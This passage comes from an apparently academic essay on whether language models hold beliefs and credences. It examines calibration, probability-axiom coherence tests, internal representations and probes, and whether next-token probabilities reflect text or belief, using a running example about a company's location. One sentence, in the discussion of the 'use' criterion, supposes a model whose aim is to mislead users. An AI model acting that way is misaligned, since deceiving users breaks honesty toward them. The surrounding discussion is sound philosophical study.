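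The study included more than 650 evaluations of models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, both base models and versions trained further as assistants. Two of the four question sets were about facts and two were mathematics problems. Each prompt included five examples in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning. The model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1. For the factual questions, a second language model reduced each response to a short answer and grouped the answers that meant the same. The largest group's share of the responses counted as the model's confidence, and that group's answer was marked right or wrong.

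Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly. Replying in a word or in a sentence made little difference, as we would expect if pooling removes the effects of phrasing. Model size also made little difference, because small models got more questions wrong but their answers were correspondingly more scattered.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by how training works. Suppose a model gives answers such as "Paris" a probability of 70 percent in cases where they are right only 60 percent of the time. It would predict its training text better if it slightly lowered the probability of every wording of its most probable answer. Training should find this improvement as long as it is easy to learn. But the model has to make the change from the first token on, so it must in some sense have information about which answer it is likely to give before it starts giving it.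 They proved that perfect calibration is equivalent to having no such improvements left to make. Other steps of the argument rest on weaker results and on the experiments.

The explanation's predictions about where calibration should fail mostly held. Training that rewards good responses doesn't encourage matching frequencies in the same way, and many of the assistant models were overconfident. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one fine-tuned on example responses were better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between responses. Step-by-step reasoning also disrupted calibration on mathematics, where a model can't predict its answer until it has worked through the problem. Base models that reasoned were underconfident because their most common answer was nearly always right on the easier problems but often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

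This is good evidence that pooled probabilities contain information about the world as well as about wording. If the model spreads its answers across several cities, it is more likely to be wrong. However, Nakkiran and colleagues measured a slightly different quantity from the 0.43 for Leeds. They took each answer's share of all the responses, without first choosing three cities, and their examples showed the model what form of answer to give, which would probably make "the" much less likely.

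Calibration is also a property of a set of answers. Matta and colleagues point out that a model that gets 40 percent of questions right could report a confidence of 0.4 every time and be perfectly calibrated, though we would learn nothing from that number about any particular question. Nakkiran and colleagues themselves expect calibration to fail on questions about common misconceptions, because these errors appear frequently in text.

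The results make it harder to combine pooling with the view of Hofweber and colleagues. They think that base models, which were the best calibrated, generally have no beliefs because they are trained to match text rather than to be truthful. They allow that a model may have beliefs after training that rewards truthful responses, but training with rewards often made calibration worse.

### Tests of the probability axioms

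Credences can match the facts on average and still be inconsistent with each other. Suppose someone treats $0.60 as a fair price for a contract that pays $1 if Fennick's head office is in Leeds, and $0.55 as a fair price for one that pays $1 if it is in London. If they buy both, they pay $1.15 and get back at most $1, so they lose at least 15 cents wherever the office is. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is open to a Dutch book exactly when it is incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution fits all of them.

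In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) report the test closest to the Minimal Assent Connection. They took 160 short texts, some of them medical, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether each label was right and, separately, whether it was not right. As in the Yes-No approximation, they divided the probability of "yes" as a first token by the total for "yes" and "no". The two resulting values for each label should add up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.293 on average, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was more probable than "yes" for both questions. For the label "entailment" (one sentence follows from another), the value for "yes" averaged 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and 0.42 for "the label is not entailment".

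When Li and colleagues added the probabilities for the three labels, the average total was 0.71. The Fennick figures sum to more than 1, as do those of Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. Jev's three probabilities summed to 1.14 on average, but the sum of its probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from 1 by only 0.064.

When Li and colleagues also had Qwen state its probabilities in writing, the average miss fell to 0.122, and the errors leaned toward "yes" instead of "no". Some of the incoherence must therefore come from the method of measurement. They also found a gap like the one between 0.43 and 0.60. When Qwen chose among the three labels, the probability of a label differed from its yes-or-no probability by 0.131 on average. All these results come from one model with its reasoning switched off, on a task that involved judging a text rather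 than recalling a fact.

In *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) tested factual completions in twelve models trained mainly to predict text, with up to 14 billion parameters. One test used pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", and another paired a sentence with its negation. A correct completion may have a low probability just because many other continuations are plausible, so they first multiplied each token's odds by roughly the number of plausible continuations. A model passed an item if the adjusted probability was above one half for one completion and below one half for the other. The models passed 9 to 32 percent of the pairs about places and 16 to 23 percent of the negations.

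These scores are terrible, but they may be weaker evidence about belief than they seem. Suppose the Fennick prompt has about ten plausible continuations. Rescaling then raises "Leeds" from 0.12 to 0.58 and "London" from 0.16 to 0.66, so the model would fail by accepting both. But the rescaled number estimates whether a token is an acceptable continuation, and two cities can both be acceptable even if only one makes the sentence true.

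A similar doubt applies to their most surprising result. Dogs are mammals, so "mammal" should score at least as high as "dog" for a golden retriever. Larger models did worse on items like this, with the pass rate falling from about 80 percent for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 45 percent for the largest. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. People usually call a golden retriever a dog, and a better text predictor will probably do the same, just as the Fennick model scores "Leeds" above "England".

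Pooling has an advantage here, because the shares of different answers to one question always sum to 1. But the arithmetic guarantees this, so it isn't evidence that the model is coherent. Testing pooled answers for coherence requires comparing different questions. Matta and colleagues did this by putting two-step questions to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 16 times each. They measured its confidence in its answer to the whole question and then to the second step alone, with the correct answer to the first step supplied. The second version should be easier, but the model was less confident about it in 31 percent of cases.

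Matta and colleagues are too strict in counting these cases as violations of probability theory. Someone who wrongly feels sure that Fennick is based in London will confidently answer "the Thames" when asked "Which river runs through the city where Fennick is based?" The same person may hesitate when asked which river runs through Leeds, where Fennick is actually based. Their credences are consistent, even though they are mistaken about Fennick. Some of the 31 percent could be cases like this.

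Their results for yes-or-no methods are harder to explain away. They showed the model its own answers to factual questions and asked it to judge each one true or false, a method close to the Minimal Assent Connection. The model's confidence levels for the different answers to a question should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 4.1 on average. A sum can be at most 1 too low, so the model must often have been nearly certain of several incompatible answers.

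Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested the probabilities that models state in words. They asked fifteen models how likely a stock's next daily return was to fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. The largest profit that someone betting against the answers could guarantee ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. On this measure, the Fennick credences would yield 7.5 cents, from 50 cents staked against each city. Irrelevant details in the prompt could make incoherence ten times worse. Andrews and Sarkar caution that they measured the coherence of responses, which may not correspond to a model's "true" beliefs.

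The strongest recent models do much better. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven recent models records and asked them to judge, for example, whether a report was true. The probability that the report is true should equal the average of its probability if the source is careful and its probability if the source is careless, weighted by how likely each is. Potash asked for each of these numbers separately and compared the model's direct answer with the average calculated from its other answers. The two differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had much larger gaps, which remained when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, larger gaps tended to go with larger errors, partly because two answers that disagree can't both be right.

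So some language models can give nearly coherent probabilities when all the relevant information is in the prompt. This doesn't support the formula of Hofweber and colleagues, because Potash used numbers the models wrote, often after reasoning, rather than the probabilities of "yes" and "no". But it does show that incoherent token probabilities in one model are a poor reason to think no language model could have coherent credences.

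### Incoherence as irrationality

Hofweber and colleagues have a reply to all such results. The probability of agreeing with "not p" ought to match the probability of disagreeing with p, but they deliberately leave this requirement out of their definition, so a model that violates it still has credences, though irrational ones. We treat people the same way. Psychologists have found that when people judge three or more exhaustive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 1, but we don't conclude that people have no degrees of belief.

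They can also explain what is wrong with incoherent credences without mentioning bets. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, takes the difference between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false), squares it and adds up the results. James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any incoherent set of credences there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever the facts turn out to be. In the Fennick case, we can replace 0.60 and 0.55 with 0.525 and 0.475:

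| Where the head office is | Brier score of 0.60 and 0.55 | Brier score of 0.525 and 0.475 |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 0.463 | 0.451 |
| London | 0.563 | 0.551 |
| Somewhere else | 0.663 | 0.501 |

The second set has the lower score in every row, so a system that aims at the truth has a reason to prefer it. Hofweber and colleagues apply this argument only to models trained to be truthful. A base model learns from text full of contradictions, so if it gives both p and "not p" a confidence above one half, it may just be reproducing that text. They admit that even in a model trained to be truthful, irrationality is hard to tell from faithful learning of inconsistent text, since training on text and training for truthfulness shape the same network.

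The reply answers the claim that anything with credences must be coherent, but it helps less with the three numbers for Leeds. An irrational person may have a credence of 0.60 in one proposition and 0.55 in another that excludes it, but 0.12, 0.43 and 0.60 are supposed to be the same system's credence in the same proposition. The conflict is between ways of measuring, and calling the model irrational doesn't tell us which of them, if any, measures a credence.

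The formula is also very easy to satisfy, because any model that gives some probability to "yes" or "no" gets a credence in every proposition put to it. A model that answered at random would have a credence of 0.5 in all of them. Hofweber and colleagues also expect that the higher a credence is, the harder the belief should be to give up when new evidence counts against it, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. Someone would have to check whether a model that scores 0.60 for Leeds needs more contrary evidence to change its answer than a model that scores 0.45.

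## Belief as an internal state that represents the fact

The first token, the pooled answers and the yes-or-no question gave three different numbers for Leeds. On the representational account, believing that Fennick is in Leeds means having an internal state that has that content and plays the role of a belief. Each number is at best an indirect sign of that state.

### A relation to a stored representation

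The best-known version of this view comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held that we think in an internal code structured like a language. He took believing something to be standing in a particular relation to a sentence in this code. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) defend a later version of Fodor's view in *Against dispositionalism*. On their version, the thoughts that tigers have stripes and that tigers are orange share a component, TIGERS, which explains why both are about the same animals. Reusable components would also explain why anyone who can think that the tiger sees the mouse can think that the mouse sees the tiger.

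One representation can serve several attitudes, as when a person believes, doubts or hopes that Fennick is in Leeds. Fodor pictured belief and desire as boxes that could hold the same sentence. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum dislike the metaphor because it suggests that all beliefs are stored in one place. They think a relation to a representation counts as belief because it follows the regularities that psychologists find in how people acquire, keep and change beliefs.

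One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is a 1959 experiment by Festinger and Carlsmith, in which people did a boring task and then, for either $1 or $20, told others that it was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's explanation is that $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 wasn't, so the people paid $1 could keep thinking of themselves as good only by changing their minds about the task.

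Their main argument against dispositionalism, which identifies belief with a pattern of tendencies, is that it doesn't explain why people have those tendencies. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs from a deck are faster and more accurate than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, although these are the same cards. A representationalist can say that the second group has to translate "spade" into "not a diamond and not a heart" before acting. A dispositionalist can report that the second group is slower, but needs something besides the tendencies themselves to explain why.

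Dispositionalists can accept that representations cause the difference and still refuse to call them beliefs. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum answer that if representations provide the whole explanation, we should identify them with the beliefs. Whichever side is right about the word "belief", the card example gives a good reason to look inside a language model. Two models could give the same answers about Fennick for different reasons and then behave differently on a new task.

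### How belief and output can come apart

Someone who can't recall a name may still recognize it. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe this as a failure of access, because the person still has the name in memory. Access comes in degrees, since a representation may be available to more or fewer mental processes, in more or fewer circumstances, and may influence behavior a lot or a little.

A language model could therefore represent Fennick's location firmly and still give "Leeds" a low probability. Suppose a hidden state halfway through the network represents the company as being in Leeds. Later layers also have to predict the wording, and because "the" often follows "is based in", they give "the" a probability of 0.30, which leaves less for "Leeds".

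However, grammar can't explain all of the Fennick distribution. Pooling the different wordings removes most of grammar's effect, yet London's probability (0.175) is still close to that of Leeds (0.195). Anyone who thinks the model firmly represents Leeds needs another explanation for this, such as a general association between British companies and London that competes with the specific fact.

Conversely, a model that has no information about Fennick might give "Leeds" a probability of 0.8 because the preceding paragraph mentions Leeds five times. The output would be confident and correct, even though no belief about the company produced it.

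Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also think that people keep beliefs in separate stores, which can contradict each other. The philosopher David Lewis, for example, once believed that Nassau Street ran roughly east–west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Similarly, a model that answers "Leeds" to one wording and "London" to another might have two representations, each of which only some prompts activate. This explanation is easy to give after seeing the answers, but it only redescribes the inconsistency unless researchers can find the two representations without relying on those answers.

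### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose criteria for deciding whether a state inside a language model is enough like a belief. They look inside partly because economists' usual methods, such as paying people for accurate forecasts, don't work on a model. But we can read and change every hidden state in a network, which nobody can do with a brain. They also thought that models' behavior was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, which is truer of a simple chatbot than of an agent that books trains.

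Researchers who treat belief as an internal state look for a representation of truth inside the model that marks a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and helps determine the output. The test has to use a complete sentence, such as "Fennick Ltd is based in Leeds", because the unfinished prompt "Fennick Ltd is based in" is neither true nor false. The test is more like recognition than recall, so a model could pass it and still struggle to produce "Leeds" by itself.

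**Accuracy** requires the state to be mostly right about things the model should know. This rules out states that vary for reasons unrelated to truth, such as sentence length. One correct reading for Fennick could be luck, so researchers would first check that the state separates true from false sentences about many well-known companies. But the most common claim online about a well-known company is nearly always true, so a state that tracks common claims would also pass this test. If most websites still list Fennick's old London address, that state would mark the wrong city for Fennick.

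**Coherence** requires the readings for related sentences to fit together. If "Fennick is based in Leeds" gets a high value, "Fennick is not based in Leeds" should get a low one, and "Leeds is where Fennick is based" should get about the same value as the original. The method should also work on combinations, such as "Fennick is based in Leeds and Paris is in France". This rules out states that only follow the wording. Some early probes failed on sentences containing "not". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but if "even" gets a high value, "odd" should get a low one. However, a consistent fiction in which Fennick is in London would also pass.

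**Uniformity** requires that one method of reading the state work across subjects. Researchers might train a probe on sentences about numbers and plants, then test it on company addresses. This rules out a detector that has only learned which city names tend to appear near company names. Herrmann and Levinstein see weak evidence that current models fail this test, and they admit that the criterion is partly for our convenience, since a state we can't find in new subjects is of little use to us. That makes it the least convincing as a condition on belief. A model might keep track of company addresses by a method it uses for nothing else and still rely on them whenever it books a train.

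**Use** requires the model's output to depend on the state in the way it should depend on a belief. This rules out information that is present in the model but doesn't affect its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers push its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably using the state. In the Fennick case, researchers could push the state for "Fennick is based in Leeds" toward falsity, ask for a train to the office, and check whether the answer changes. The results are hard to interpret because the effect of a belief depends on the system's aims. For example, a model whose aim was to mislead the user would also need the right address, to avoid giving it.

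A state can meet each of the four criteria to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein think that the better it meets them, the more sense it makes to call it a belief. None of the criteria requires "Leeds" to be the most probable next token.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives three conditions for part of a network to represent something, whether or not the representation is a belief. Harding divides the network at some layer, so that the earlier layers produce hidden states and the later layers turn them into an output. The hidden states represent a property of the input if they carry information about it, the network uses this information to do its task, and a hidden state could in principle misrepresent the property.

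Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives the standard measure of information:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

H(X) is the entropy of X, or how surprising its value is on average, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once we know Y. If half the companies in a sample are in Leeds and half are in London, the location has an entropy of 1 bit. If a hidden state indicates the right city for 90 percent of each group, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the state carries about 0.53 bits of information about the location. We can't do this calculation for Fennick alone, because its address doesn't vary. Evidence that a state carries information about Fennick's location has to come from how similar states behave for other companies.

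A state can easily carry information about a fact, so Harding also requires that the system use that information. Yetman adds that the use must fit the information's content and make the system's behavior robust, meaning insensitive to small changes in circumstances. A person can use a map of Toronto to find a street or to soak up spilled milk, but only the first use depends on what the map shows. By this standard, a state probably doesn't represent where Fennick is if it raises the probability of "Leeds" after one prompt but doesn't affect the model's answers to any other question about the company.

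The third condition, misrepresentation, is there to explain errors. In one of Harding's examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation requires a state that registers parts of speech and has registered the wrong one. Some definitions of information rule out such mistakes. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) note in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that a state can carry the information that something is so only if it really is so. In that sense, no state could carry the information that Fennick is in London. Correlation is looser and allows for error.

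In Fennick's case, the third condition helps to separate having a false belief from having no belief. A model might have states that usually match companies to their cities but indicate London for Fennick, in which case it would misrepresent where Fennick is. Another model might have no such state for Fennick and favor London only because many British companies are there. Both could give "London" a probability of 0.16. Herrmann and Levinstein don't list misrepresentation separately, because any state that marks sentences as true can mark a false one as true.

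### Propositional interpretability

Knowing which concepts are active in a network isn't enough to identify its beliefs. States for "Fennick" and "Leeds" might both be active because the company is in Leeds, because it has just left, or because a user has asked whether it is there. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, therefore argues for explaining AI systems in terms of their attitudes to whole propositions. A system that represents a proposition might believe it, want it to be true, or suppose it for the sake of argument. His long-term goal is "thought logging", which would produce a running list of a system's goals, judgments and credences.

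Chalmers groups theories of what a state represents by whether they appeal to information or to use. Information concerns what comes before the state. If a unit in a network typically becomes active when the input shows a cat, it probably represents cats. Use concerns what the state causes. If amplifying the unit makes the system talk about cats, that is also evidence that it represents them. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither is enough alone. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and the way a state is used often fits several interpretations equally well.

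He judges that causal tracing relies "almost wholly on use". Researchers add noise to the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and then look for hidden states that bring back "Paris" when restored. They count a state as representing the tower's location because of its effect on the output, without checking whether the state also varies with where things are. If restoring a state raised the probability of "Leeds" in the Fennick prompt, the state might represent the company's location, or it might only promote the word "Leeds" or the names of northern cities.

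Probes rely mostly on information and so have the opposite weakness. The two kinds of evidence are stronger together. In one study that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its hidden states. When they changed a state so that it indicated a white piece instead of a black one, the network chose moves that suited the new position. A similar result for Fennick would need a state that matches companies to cities across many examples and that also changes the model's answers and bookings when researchers alter it.

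Chalmers allows us to explain a system this way even if it has no mind, because he includes "generalized" attitudes that even a thermostat may have. He also rejects the idea that belief must follow human psychology, since that would rule out Martians who seem to believe things but whose minds work differently. This is a fair objection to Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum if they mean their regularities to cover every possible believer. A language model could represent where a company is without being able to feel uncomfortable about having lied for $1.

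### Three meanings of "stored"

When researchers say that a network stores a fact, they could mean at least three things.

- **An explicit item.** One part of the network, such as a few weights in an MLP layer, responds to "Fennick Ltd" and supplies "Leeds".
- **A distributed pattern.** Many weights across the network each contribute a little, and together they yield "Leeds" when the prompt mentions Fennick. The same weights also help to produce thousands of other facts.
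- **A capacity to compute.** The network has nothing that links Fennick directly to Leeds, but it can work out the answer. It might have the information that Fennick's postcode begins with LS and that LS postcodes belong to the Leeds area.

Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs from active judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even when asleep, and Chalmers thinks a network's counterpart of such a standing belief would be in its weights. An active judgment would be in its activations, which include the hidden states. Probes and activation patching examine hidden states while the model processes a prompt. They can show that the network has arrived at "Leeds", but it could have done so by retrieving an item, combining many small contributions or working it out.

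A probability of 0.12 is compatible with all three. An explicit item can be definite and still be outweighed by other influences on the output, which best fits the idea of a firm belief behind a weak answer. If the fact is a distributed pattern, the low probability may show that the pattern itself is weak or that similar companies interfere with it, and there may be no firmer version elsewhere in the network. If the model has to compute the fact, it may not have enough layers to finish before the first token, in which case it should do much better when it can write out the postcode before answering. The model might also give a probability of 0.12 if it had stored nothing about Fennick and was guessing among big cities.

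An explicitly stored item isn't automatically a belief. Yetman contrasts representation with looking up a memorized entry in a table. If "Fennick Ltd is based in" triggers "Leeds" but the model can't use the city for anything else, the network has only stored how a phrase continues, and the case for calling that a belief is weak. A capacity spread across the network might guide answers, inferences and bookings much more reliably.

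The answer may vary from fact to fact within one network. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that neural networks can contain several kinds of representation with different structures. A model could represent the Eiffel Tower explicitly and have only a faint pattern for Fennick.

### Too many representations

Schwitzgebel objects to what he calls "industrial-strength" representationalism, which he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), he defines it by four claims. In standard cases, a belief requires a representation with exactly that content. The representation is either present or absent, with almost nothing in between. Beliefs cause actions and inferences because of their specific contents. And each action comes from a specific set of beliefs rather than others that are nearly the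 same.

His example is Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on for every larger number. Even without these beliefs about quantity, she has beliefs about the beer's brand, price, container and location. Nine such features with ten possible values each would give a billion closely related beliefs. If she stored only one percent of them separately, she would still need ten million representations just for the beer in her fridge. Similarly, a model that represents Fennick as being in Leeds would seem to believe that it isn't in Paris, Lyon or Osaka.

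The usual reply distinguishes core beliefs, which a person stores, from tacit or derived beliefs, which follow quickly from them. Cynthia, for example, might store only that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the refrigerator door. Schwitzgebel answers that this gives up the original claim for nearly all beliefs, and that it also counts too many things as beliefs. Anyone who knows the rule about adding up digits can quickly work out that 112 isn't divisible by 3, but most people didn't believe it until they did the sum. Everything also follows from a contradiction, so a model that stored both Leeds and London as Fennick's only base would tacitly believe every claim, including obviously false ones.

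The contradiction is the less serious problem, because representationalists can count as beliefs only the conclusions a system would actually draw, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's separate stores could keep conflicting items apart. The harder problem is saying how quickly a system must derive a conclusion for it to count as a belief.

Schwitzgebel also doubts that anyone could test which beliefs are core. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum suggest measuring reaction times, because someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm it faster than the claim that there are fewer than 127. They accept that other things affect speed, such as how long ago the person last used the information, and Schwitzgebel thinks such effects would be too hard to separate. Language models allow a more direct test. Researchers could change whatever makes a model place Fennick in Leeds so that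 it outputs "Bristol", and then ask for the region. An answer of "the south-west" would probably mean that the model was deriving the region from the city, while "the north" would probably mean that it had a separate record of the region.

### Belief without sharp edges

Schwitzgebel's other objection is that people gain and lose beliefs gradually. Someone may take decades to forget an old acquaintance's name, and there may be no moment when the belief disappears. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum reply that the name may remain in storage while access to it fades. They give a similar reply about Geraldine, the mother who denies that her son smokes marijuana but acts as if she suspects it. They think she fully believes both that he smokes it and that he doesn't.

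Their reply works well when there is separate evidence that the representation remains, as when the person recognizes the name at once. It fits a neural network less well. Each step of training changes many weights by tiny amounts, so a link between Fennick and Leeds can grow stronger over thousands of steps. Choosing one step as the moment when the representation appeared would be arbitrary.

Commenting on Schwitzgebel's *Industrial-Grade Realism about Beliefs That P* (2019), Mandelbaum called the description of his position fair, apart from some quibbles, and agreed that deep learning seems at odds with a language of thought. This didn't worry him, because he doesn't think deep learning is a model of the human mind. But if belief requires discrete, sentence-like representations, a language model may have no beliefs, however confidently it answers. Mandelbaum also mentioned Quilty-Dunn's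 more cautious point that it is hard to know what deep learning networks end up representing.

Representationalists can relax these requirements. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum say that the language-like structure is optional, and Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria allow a state to be belief-like to a degree. Schwitzgebel thinks that representationalism then explains less. If the state inside the model doesn't have the content "Fennick is in Leeds", we can no longer explain the booking of a train to Leeds by citing a stored representation with that content. This loss is small if one state, whatever its format, reliably guides everything the model does about Fennick's location, but much greater if a different mixture of states produces each answer.

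## The view that next-token probabilities are about text and not belief

Suppose researchers find a state inside a base model that represents Fennick as being in Leeds and helps produce the model's answers. A sceptic can still deny that the model believes anything about Fennick, for three independent reasons. The first concerns what the model's internal states are for, the second concerns what its probabilities estimate, and the third is that nobody has a reliable way to measure a model's confidence.

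### Truth as the standard for belief

An easy argument that language models have beliefs is that they know many things, and knowing something involves believing it. Hofweber and colleagues reply that a model may merely carry information, as tracks in the snow carry information about local wildlife.

They are willing to assume that a model's internal states represent the world, because their argument doesn't depend on denying it. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant also represents something, and there is nothing wrong with imagining it when it's false. Someone who falsely believes it has made a mistake, even if the belief gives them useful confidence in the kitchen. A false belief is always defective, which is what philosophers mean when they call truth the norm of belief.

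Training adjusts a base model only to make its probabilities match text. Hofweber and colleagues infer that the model's internal states are supposed to help with this and are defective only when they make the predictions worse. On this view, the states aren't beliefs, because truth isn't their standard of correctness.

Suppose that a tenth of the training sentences beginning "The shape of the Earth is" continue with "flat" and the rest with "round". A base model that gives "flat" a probability of 0.10 predicts this text as well as possible. Its average loss (the negative logarithm that training reduces) is about 0.33. A model that gave "flat" only 0.01 would be closer to the truth, but its average loss would be about 0.47, so further training would raise that probability. Similarly, if most websites still list Fennick's old London address, a base model that gives London the highest probability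 is predicting text well.

Hofweber and colleagues apply the argument even to a model that has built a detailed picture of the world to predict text. An inaccurate picture might be simpler and predict text better, in which case its inaccuracy wouldn't be a flaw.

Hofweber and colleagues leave open that some language models have beliefs, because further training can give internal states a new purpose. If human raters reward truthful answers, training favors states that help the model to be truthful. A camera could have a similar effect by making the states respond to how things are. So could training text that developers chose because it was true. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because it doesn't change what the states are supposed to do. Hofweber and colleagues admit that these links to truth are imperfect. Raters reward what they believe to be true, and a camera shows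 only how things look, though philosophers raise the same worry about human eyes.

The emphasis on purpose has an odd consequence. Suppose two developers train identical networks on the same true text, but one chose the text for its accuracy and the other chose it because it was cheap. The networks have the same weights and give the same answers about Fennick, but on this view only the first is a candidate for having beliefs. Anyone who thinks belief depends on what a system does or represents has a reason to reject the argument.

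Most tracing studies use base models. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, a state found in such a model can represent where a company is, but it isn't a belief, however strongly it affects the output. Researchers looking for beliefs would have to study models trained for truthfulness.

### Continuing a text and answering a question

Even if a model has beliefs, its next-token probabilities may not express them. In *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for ICML 2026, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue that researchers use these probabilities for three tasks that call for different numbers. The tasks are estimating a distribution over text (how often each continuation occurs), predicting a response (the single answer most likely to be right), and estimating how likely events in the world are.

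The main example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 60 percent of the time, but writers like to mention heads, so "heads" appears in 70 percent of texts about such tosses. A model of text should then give "heads" a probability of 0.7. A model that has to guess the next toss should always output "heads", which will be right 60 percent of the time. Outputting "heads" at random in 60 percent of its answers would make it right only 52 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Neither model's ideal output gives the coin's actual probability of 0.6.

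The same applies to Fennick. Suppose 12 percent of texts beginning "Fennick Ltd is based in" continue with "Leeds", but the available evidence makes it 43 percent likely that the company is based in Leeds, with every other city less likely.

| Task | Ideal output for the coin | Ideal output for Fennick |
|---|---|---|
| Continue a text as people would | "heads" with probability 0.7 | "Leeds" with probability 0.12 |
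| Give the answer most likely to be right | "heads" with probability 1 | "Leeds" with probability 1 |
| State how likely the answer is | "60 percent" | "43 percent" |

A small change in the prompt can change the task. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a probability roughly equal to how often it follows that phrase in ordinary text. If the prompt instead asks which word is most likely to follow the phrase, and "are" is the most common continuation, the model should give "are" a probability close to 1. Hu and Levy (2023) expected a perfect model to give the same probabilities in both cases. Wagner and Abend think this confuses the two tasks, so a difference between the results doesn't show that the model is deficient.

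A base model learns to estimate a distribution over text. Later training changes the task by rewarding individual responses, and the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on the best one. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution, so a chatbot's probabilities are a compromise between matching that distribution and maximizing reward.

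Wagner and Abend use this to explain why chatbots often seem overconfident. In an example from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), two models are asked for Mark Bils's date of birth. One answers "March 22, 1958" and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If this date is the best guess available, both models should produce it every time, so a high probability of producing it doesn't mean the model is confident about it. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to treat the gap between this probability and the rate of correct answers as a failure of calibration.

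Many researchers treat output probabilities as evidence of what a model represents. In *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, Katz (2026) infers a model's judgment from the probabilities it gives to each number on a rating scale, such as 1 to 5. Katz sees a theoretical advantage over asking the model how confident it is, because the probabilities come directly from the distribution it learned. But a high probability may reflect how often a word appears in similar text, not what the model believes. In one of Katz's own examples, "Paris" is a likely ending for "The capital of France is" because the model has learned this fact, or at least, Katz adds, because the word appears more often at the end of such sentences.

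Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state its probabilities in words or numbers. An accurate response then includes the uncertainty, so being accurate doesn't conflict with being unsure. They concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities but think better training could fix this.

Their distinction is compatible with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that base models are well calibrated once answers with the same meaning are pooled. The text after a quiz question is nearly always the correct answer, so a model that doesn't remember the answer predicts the text best by giving each possible answer the probability that it is right. The probability of the text is then nearly the same as the probability of the fact. It is a worse guide to the fact on subjects where writers repeat an old address or leave out what everyone knows. Wagner and Abend cite evidence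 that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom say that a banana is yellow.

Tracing studies usually give a base model an unfinished sentence, so the model's task is to continue a text. A low probability for "Leeds" need not be a sign of doubt, because the Fennick answer can be worded in other ways. If researchers raise that probability by changing a hidden state, they may have changed only the model's estimate of how the text will be worded.

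### Whether anyone is measuring credence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street examine statements such as "the model is 75 percent confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*". They ask what scientists mean by such statements, whether models have credences, and whether the usual methods could detect them.

They argue that scientists generally mean these statements literally. The statements look like descriptions of fact, and scientists support them with measurements. They can't be shorthand for claims about next tokens, because they concern films and countries as well as words. Reading them as a way of talking about useful numbers extracted from a model, whether or not the model has any confidence, doesn't fit the aims of researchers who want models to be honest. Those researchers distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that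 imitates a well-calibrated person, which makes sense only if they think a model can have confidence to report.

Taken literally, the statements are all false if models have no credences. Keeling and Street understand a credence as a real mental state that helps cause behavior, and they allow that a computer could have one. The most promising argument is that credences would explain what models can do. Some models, for example, can move through a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout. They might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, but they might also rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes that separate true sentences from false ones are only weak evidence for credences, because a probe would also succeed if a model had desires that happened to match the truth, and even a state that resembled belief might not come in degrees.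 Keeling and Street concluded in 2024 that models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence was inconclusive.

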